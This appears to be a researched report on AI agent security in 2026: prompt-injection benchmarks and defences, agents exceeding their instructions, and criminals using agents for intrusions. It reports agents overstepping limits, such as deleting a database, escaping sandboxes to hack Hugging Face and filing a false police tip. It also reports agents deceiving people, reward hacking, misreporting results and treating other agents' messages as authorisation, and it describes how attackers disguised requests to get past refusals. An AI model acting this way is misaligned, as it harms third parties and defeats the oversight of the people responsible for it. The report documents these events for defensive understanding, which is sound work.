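Testing a model against a fixed collection of attacks shows only how well it resists those attacks. *AutoPI* notes that defences that scored well on fixed collections have repeatedly failed when the attacker adapted to them, and recommends that every result state how many attempts the attacker had.

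A model's security score can become outdated within months. In July 2026, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added newer scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

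Gray Swan also trained a stronger automated attacker for programming tasks. It practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 91% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, cut the success rate to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The test did not include auto mode's check on outgoing actions.

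With Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded without probes, but every successful attack hijacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes requests to Opus 4.8 when a separate filter suspects that they involve hacking. This safeguard against misuse by customers made it easier for outsiders to hijack the agent, at least in this test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, switching models made no measurable difference.

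Anthropic thinks the conditions of the programming test strongly favour the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly which system they face and risk detection with each attempt. That is true of attacks on a company's private agent, but an attacker can buy a subscription to Claude Code and practise on it without the eventual victim noticing.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to download an archive and then run a harmless-looking program that loaded a malicious file from it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that three versions of the attack, each run five times, succeeded three, three and four times. Three successes in five runs prove that the attack works, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

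Willison (2026) reports in *27th August 2026* that Claude noticed the malware in a few runs and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed instructions from the website. Instead, it misjudged what its own command would do. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, which covered only prompt injection. But users who took that zero to mean that outsiders could not take over Claude Code were wrong.

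OpenAI's own tests also show that attacks hidden in material from a tool still succeed more often than attacks in the user's own message. According to August 2026 figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of attacks in tool material succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% of those in the user's message. In October, Cross reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded.

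Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that better models alone will not solve the problem. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks against 19 models in long tasks and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of attacking agents that shared notes as they searched for injections that worked. Even the most robust and capable models remained vulnerable to the strongest versions of the group. The security company PromptArmor advertises successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, and believes that no other benchmark has achieved this.

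### Defences in the model

Developers train models to give the builder's and user's instructions priority over anything in a document or tool result. This training requires nothing from the builder and accounts for most of the progress in 2026. In July, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. But training only makes a model less likely to obey an attacker, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

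A builder can also instruct the agent to ignore commands in the material it reads. *INFUSE* found this to be the most effective single defence it tested, though its effect on agents' normal work varied by model. Filters designed for chatbots did poorly because they detect harmful conversation, and an injected instruction can read like routine office text.

Warnings did much worse in *MINE* (2026), which tested defences on Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model. The model had to answer questions about documents that contained injected instructions. With one kind of warning, 61% of the attacks succeeded, and with another, 80% did. The attacker had written the injections to match each document's topic, and a newer model might have resisted more of them.

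Filtering the incoming text can make an agent much worse at its ordinary work. The success rate of attacks therefore means little without a measure of how much of that work the agent can still do. In the same test, two defences stopped nearly all attacks, but mainly by discarding the document, and the model then answered only 6% and 10% of the questions correctly. The paper's own method, which tries to remove only the suspicious passage, let 5% of attacks through and kept accuracy at 85%. On longer documents, however, 23% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 65%.

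### Defences in the agent's design

A builder can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit what happens when it does. Rescorla calls this current best practice, because no known defence reliably stops prompt injection. The builder can require human approval for actions, check them automatically, or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what the agent can affect. The builder can also design the agent so that outside text never reaches the part that chooses actions.

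The workshop's agent could use two models. One reads the invoice but has no tools. It returns only an order number, a supplier number, an amount and a due date, and ordinary code rejects anything else. The other model has the payment tool and receives only those four values. The fraudster's line about a new bank account then has no effect, because none of the four fields can carry it and the account number comes from the workshop's own records.

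This also blocks honest messages. If the supplier really changes banks, the bookkeeper has to update the record by hand. If an invoice includes a note that half the timber will arrive next week and the workshop should pay only for the first half, the note never reaches the second model. The builder could add a comment field, but the fraudster could write in it too.

Another design has the agent choose all its steps before it reads any outside text. The invoice can then supply an amount but cannot add a step, such as changing a bank account. This works if the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay a particular invoice, but not if they ask it to deal with whatever has arrived in the inbox, because the agent has to read the emails to know what to do. Programming and research agents constantly face the same problem, because their job is to read unfamiliar material and decide what to do next.

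Neither design guarantees that the information is true. The fraudster can still inflate an invoice, so the code has to compare the amount with the order. Rescorla gives the example of an attacker who uses hidden text to make a model review a research paper favourably. The model needs no tools to write that review, so restricting its actions doesn't help.

Smaller changes can be much less disruptive. If the workshop gives the agent a separate mailbox for invoices, the agent cannot reach the salary letters, whatever instructions an email contains. If the bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit, the agent cannot send money to the fraudster's new account. The bookkeeper then has to forward the occasional misdirected invoice and add each new supplier to the list before the agent can pay it.

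## What happens when an agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker?

An agent's permissions usually allow more than its deployer intends, so the agent can cause harm with valid logins and without any break-in.

Suppose the furniture workshop's agent has to pay an invoice, but its login for the accounting system has expired. The agent can open every message in the mailbox. If the owner once emailed the bookkeeper an administrator password, the agent could find it, log in and pay the timber supplier its $840, with no outsider involved. But the workshop gave the agent access to the mailbox so that it could read invoices, and never authorised it to use the owner's password, which would also let it change the payroll.

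### Damage in ordinary use

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs programs for its customers. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The agent could delete the records because it had access to the live database during development, and the freeze was only a written instruction, like the workshop's $2,000 limit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development and live databases separate.

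An agent sometimes exceeds its instructions because it has lost one of them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing without approval. The inbox was so large that the harness shortened the conversation history. By Yue's account, the shortened version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The agent had access to delete mail, although it only needed to read mail to make suggestions.

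In other cases, nobody thought to set a limit. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find a desktop computer on the local network and connect to it. The agent did so, then updated the computer's software and edited its startup settings, after which the computer would not start. The agent had remote access that let it run commands on the computer, and Shlegeris had not told it to stop once it had connected.

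People publish such stories because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone or concealed what it had done. The catalogue covers only deliberate overreach, not honest mistakes, and doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

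### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Organisations that test models keep fuller records. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access to download tools. AISI had not authorised them to act against anyone outside the simulation, but it had not told them not to.

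AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers several cases close calls because alert people stopped the agent and no technical barrier would have done so.

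Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would overstep elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI partly blames the task, because in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents recognised that they were affecting real people.

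The actions began on July 25. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and arranging an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

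### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AISI gave its agents the internet access they misused, but agents in OpenAI's tests that summer gained access the company had tried to withhold. OpenAI was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

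OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent messaging other agents through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents were online again. The main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

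The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the answer the test asked for, but had read online that the grader also checked how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include this check, so continuing could not have improved their scores.

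Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found that the research model had earned rewards in training for solving tasks with tools and access it was not supposed to use. This is called reward hacking: getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Reward hacking became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

Some agents also treated messages from other agents as authorisation. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and that its task did not extend to Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve this. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and one proposal to email the owner of a dataset ended when another agent objected.

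OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. As of August 26, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests and training that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

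A month later, similar concerns led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

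### A false murder tip and 72 days of silence

An agent can overstep even when its task doesn't involve hacking. On July 18, 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model in customer use since 2025, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the site contained no description.

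Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", the company said in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody at Anthropic noticed the false tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police heard about it in the second week of October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The department called the delay unacceptable.

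Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the tip with other cases. Claude models had run commands on outside servers and obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In one, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work on a statistics project, much as a customer would, when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

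Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete the task as given. The tip is an exception because nothing had blocked the model, and Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. In response to these incidents, the company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also says that a new tool blocked every described case in testing.

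A more serious action went unnoticed for longer, from January to August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers it and three other cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed the other three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the January case, which staff found while preparing records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first stage of that scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed harm that left no such signs.

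### Cheating that spreads

The "GO" message at OpenAI was one episode in a chaotic test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested under controlled conditions whether one agent's misconduct leads others to copy it. The study, published in November, included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

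Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. The software accepted any code that passed the tests, including the forbidden code.

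| What the agent had in front of it | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, with no team | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had checked | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows the agents that see it how to write code that passes the test. Approval made copying considerably more likely. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

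Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents did so. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that said code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. A builder could easily write a line like that without meaning it as permission to cheat.

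Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings did much less once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

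Agents did not always keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Many of the main figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the problems involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid did not test whether an invoice agent would start splitting large payments after reading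 that a colleague's agent had done so.

### From tests to customers' agents

The worst of the summer's incidents happened under conditions few customers share. The agents were told to hack something, some of their tasks were impossible, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and these agents became more likely to join in the others' messaging the longer they worked. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

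Safeguards in the products also make a large difference. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and designed them after it knew what had gone wrong. A builder who writes a separate harness and instructions doesn't automatically get that protection. Filters against hacking wouldn't have helped Lemkin or Yue, because deleting a record or an email is normal for an authorised program.

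In a simulated copy of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates it calls concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems, where a model might hold back. But in the four original incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation when it was actually online, so a model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real is not safe in a badly configured test.

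Persistence matters more for customers, who routinely hit obstacles such as expired passwords, missing files and website fees. Anthropic reported signs of the problem in its own offices as early as February 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 had on rare occasions sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and had aggressively acquired login tokens during internal pilot use. The workshop's agent, faced with an expired login, could similarly go looking for the owner's password without a hacking task or a disabled filter.

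Customers are also less likely to notice when an agent exceeds its instructions. AISI had a security team on duty and still took three days to spot its agents' actions, and Anthropic took 72 days to find one false form in its own records. A twelve-person workshop has only its bank statement and the builder's log to check. If its agent logged in with the owner's password and paid the right supplier the right amount, the bank statement would look normal.

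## How are agents used to attack other people's systems?

Attackers now use agents for much of the work of a break-in. The agents look for weak systems, try passwords and sort through the data they steal. A developer can ban attackers who have accounts with it, but those who use a customer's stolen API key are harder to stop. It cannot stop attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

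### What an agent changes

Suppose a thief wants the furniture workshop's payroll records. The thief has to find a workshop system that can be reached from the internet, get in through a software flaw or with a stolen password, find the records, and copy them. An agent can do this in the same kind of loop it would use to pay invoices, with tools that scan networks and test logins. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the software for this an "agentic offensive framework". Programmers first built such frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points.

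Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's finding that these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run on many targets. They also require less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the criminals gave an agent a stolen password and a general goal, and left it to explore a network they didn't understand. One attack went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

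When agents make attacks cheaper, smaller victims become worth attacking. A workshop with twelve employees may yield too little money to justify a week of a skilled hacker's time but enough to justify running an agent for a few hours.

Attackers who use agents still break in mostly through old methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software. People still choose the targets, review what the agent has taken and make money from it. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. The agent frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

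### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave the first full account of an attack carried out mostly by an agent. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, disclosed it in November, and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

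The group used Claude Code, connected to common security tools through MCP. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. Their framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. That puts the agent at about L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the same level as the workshop's invoice agent.

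The model exaggerated its results, so the operators had the extra work of checking them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. By then the group had stolen data.

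Some researchers urged caution about the case because it had little independent validation, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could check. Its estimate of how much of the work the model did rests partly on the pace of requests, which reached several per second. That pace proves automation, but doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model. Anthropic also had mixed interests, because the case exposed a failure of its safeguards but also advertised what its model could do.

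### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists some of the attackers' servers and domains, and because Microsoft had published its own account of one group's methods in July.

| Attackers | Targets and results | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African authority | Rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it |
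| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Data from about 200 organisations, all customers of one software company | Did nearly all the work, including copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; student data and citizens' records taken | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, even while the operators were away |
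| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets linked to European politics; access to at least 14 | Scouted websites, reviewed code and checked one another's findings |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model | Repeated one method of attack, adapting it to each company |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards with greatly limiting harmful use. The absence of cases could also mean that attackers didn't need those models, or that some avoided detection.

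The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the period to 2027, AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions mainly by improving existing methods, and the 2026 cases fit that well. The agency also thought only highly capable states would get the full benefit in advanced operations in the near term. Anthropic now argues that AI has given criminals and activists abilities that only states used to have, but its own cases only partly support this. The activist broke into a third of the targets alone, but the Russian group had malware for Windows, Android and iPhones and had taken over the Wi-Fi systems of companies serving hotels.

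Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they coordinated the AI's work than for their technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing.

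### Autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold in a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The agency named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. Martin notes that attackers reportedly used it in an October incident at the European Commission.

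Artex is open-source software from July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. GitHub removed it on October 8, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI to automate attacks on critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the term a Trump administration order prescribes for AI. The FBI did not name victims or culprits or say how many incidents there had been. That week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security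 Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

The British and American agencies agree that attacks using agents are rising, but neither has published a count. Part of the rise could come from better detection. The FBI tells investigators to look for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords.

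The FBI's advice also applies to the workshop. The FBI says a system that reads outside material, such as suppliers' invoices, should be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval. Under that rule, the bookkeeper would have to approve even the $840 timber payment.

### The Cathedral intrusion

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded US government office, had founded Cathedral months earlier. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

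Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of systems, but says they did not reach source code, model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. Both companies could be right about how long the attack took if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt.

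They also disagree about whether the test was proper. Chowdhary describes it as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all its testing and overstated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it followed research standards and accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells security services and gains from an alarming result, while Anthropic was less than four weeks from its stock market debut and had reason to play the result down. As of late October, Cathedral's report was still a draft, and nobody had named the vendors or the flaws.

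### Which attacks a developer can stop

Developers have the most control when attackers use their own accounts, because developers can monitor the requests and close the accounts. But the 2025 campaign shows that developers can act too late to protect some victims.

An attacker who uses a stolen API key can send requests that appear to come from an honest customer, who also pays for them. Attackers find such keys in public code, phone apps and the networks they break into. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer can cancel a key once it notices the theft, but the customer's own agents then stop working until they have a new key.

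Attackers also get stolen access through resellers. One group sold cheap access to what it called Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. In another case, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, outsiders used a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, though reportedly not for hacking.

Developers can do nothing about an attack that runs on a downloaded model. In June, the newsletter writer Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had caught up with the leading ones, so the debate about restricting Claude Mythos was moot. In July, the news site Semafor called open-weight models nearly as capable as the leading ones and noted that attackers can easily remove their safeguards. Rescorla was more cautious that month, estimating that the best Chinese models usually lag by six months to a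 year, although some tests showed newer ones to be competitive. Many attacks exploit old weaknesses, so a model that is several months behind may be good enough.

The evidence doesn't show what share of attacks uses each route. The NCSC attributes the autumn rise largely to frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", but gives no proportions. Three of the five cases in the table above involved stolen keys, but Anthropic selected those cases from misuse of its own models and can't see attacks run through other companies' services or on downloaded models. A victim usually sees only the traffic reaching its network, which may look the same whichever model produced it.

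### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. The UK government uses the leading models to look for flaws in its own systems, as Witts reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (2026). Some developers also give verified security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. In October 2026, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

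An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as an agent finds it, while a defender has to confirm it, write and test a fix, and get every user to install the fix. Publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, and they then rush to exploit systems that don't yet have it.

In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security said it had found dozens of flaws in MCP-based connectors that agents use (Matthews, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, 2026). Fixes were available for the five flaws it had made public, but not for many of those it had reported privately. The firm did not report a break-in at Anthropic itself.

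When the NCSC published its annual review on November 3, experts had not yet seen attacks exploiting flaws rise in line with the number of flaws found. But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Rescorla also thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

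The NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The FBI recommends that large organisations have software immediately cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the decision afterwards. The furniture workshop can install updates promptly and close accounts it no longer uses, but if the flaw is in its accounting software, it has to wait for the supplier's fix.

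## Who gets access to the models, and how are they checked?

Most builders need only an account to start using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies ask for more when a customer wants help with security work that their models would otherwise refuse, and they reserve some models for customers they have approved. The checks can show who holds an account and make the account harder to steal, but they can't show what the customer's agent will do.

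### Country and photo ID

Anthropic has a Supported Regions Policy and a usage policy. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ban an account opened from an unsupported location or used by someone under 18.

Anthropic is also introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". It may ask customers for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. It doesn't list those capabilities, so a builder can't tell in advance whether a project will trigger a check. The customer shows a passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, runs the checks, which typically take less than five minutes. It doesn't accept scans, digital IDs or employee badges.

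The check covers the account holder, who may have little to do with the agent's daily work. For example, the furniture workshop's invoice agent sends its requests through the bookkeeping software company's account, so Anthropic could check someone at that company without learning anything about the workshop's owner or bookkeeper.

### What an ordinary account can use

Ordinary accounts have a model's standard safeguards, which can be strict. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being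 "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a classifier that blocks only obviously dangerous requests misses some attacks, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless too. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get a blocked request through, but that request is likely to be one of the harmless ones.

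A wide safety margin hinders legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix the flaws and an attacker who wants to exploit them could both type this request. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign took advantage of this by telling Claude that its members worked for security firms. An AI developer needs evidence from outside the conversation to help the programmer and refuse the attacker.

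### OpenAI's Daybreak

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to collect such evidence. It came with GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for security work, and $10 million in API credits for defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. The model refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work from approved customers.

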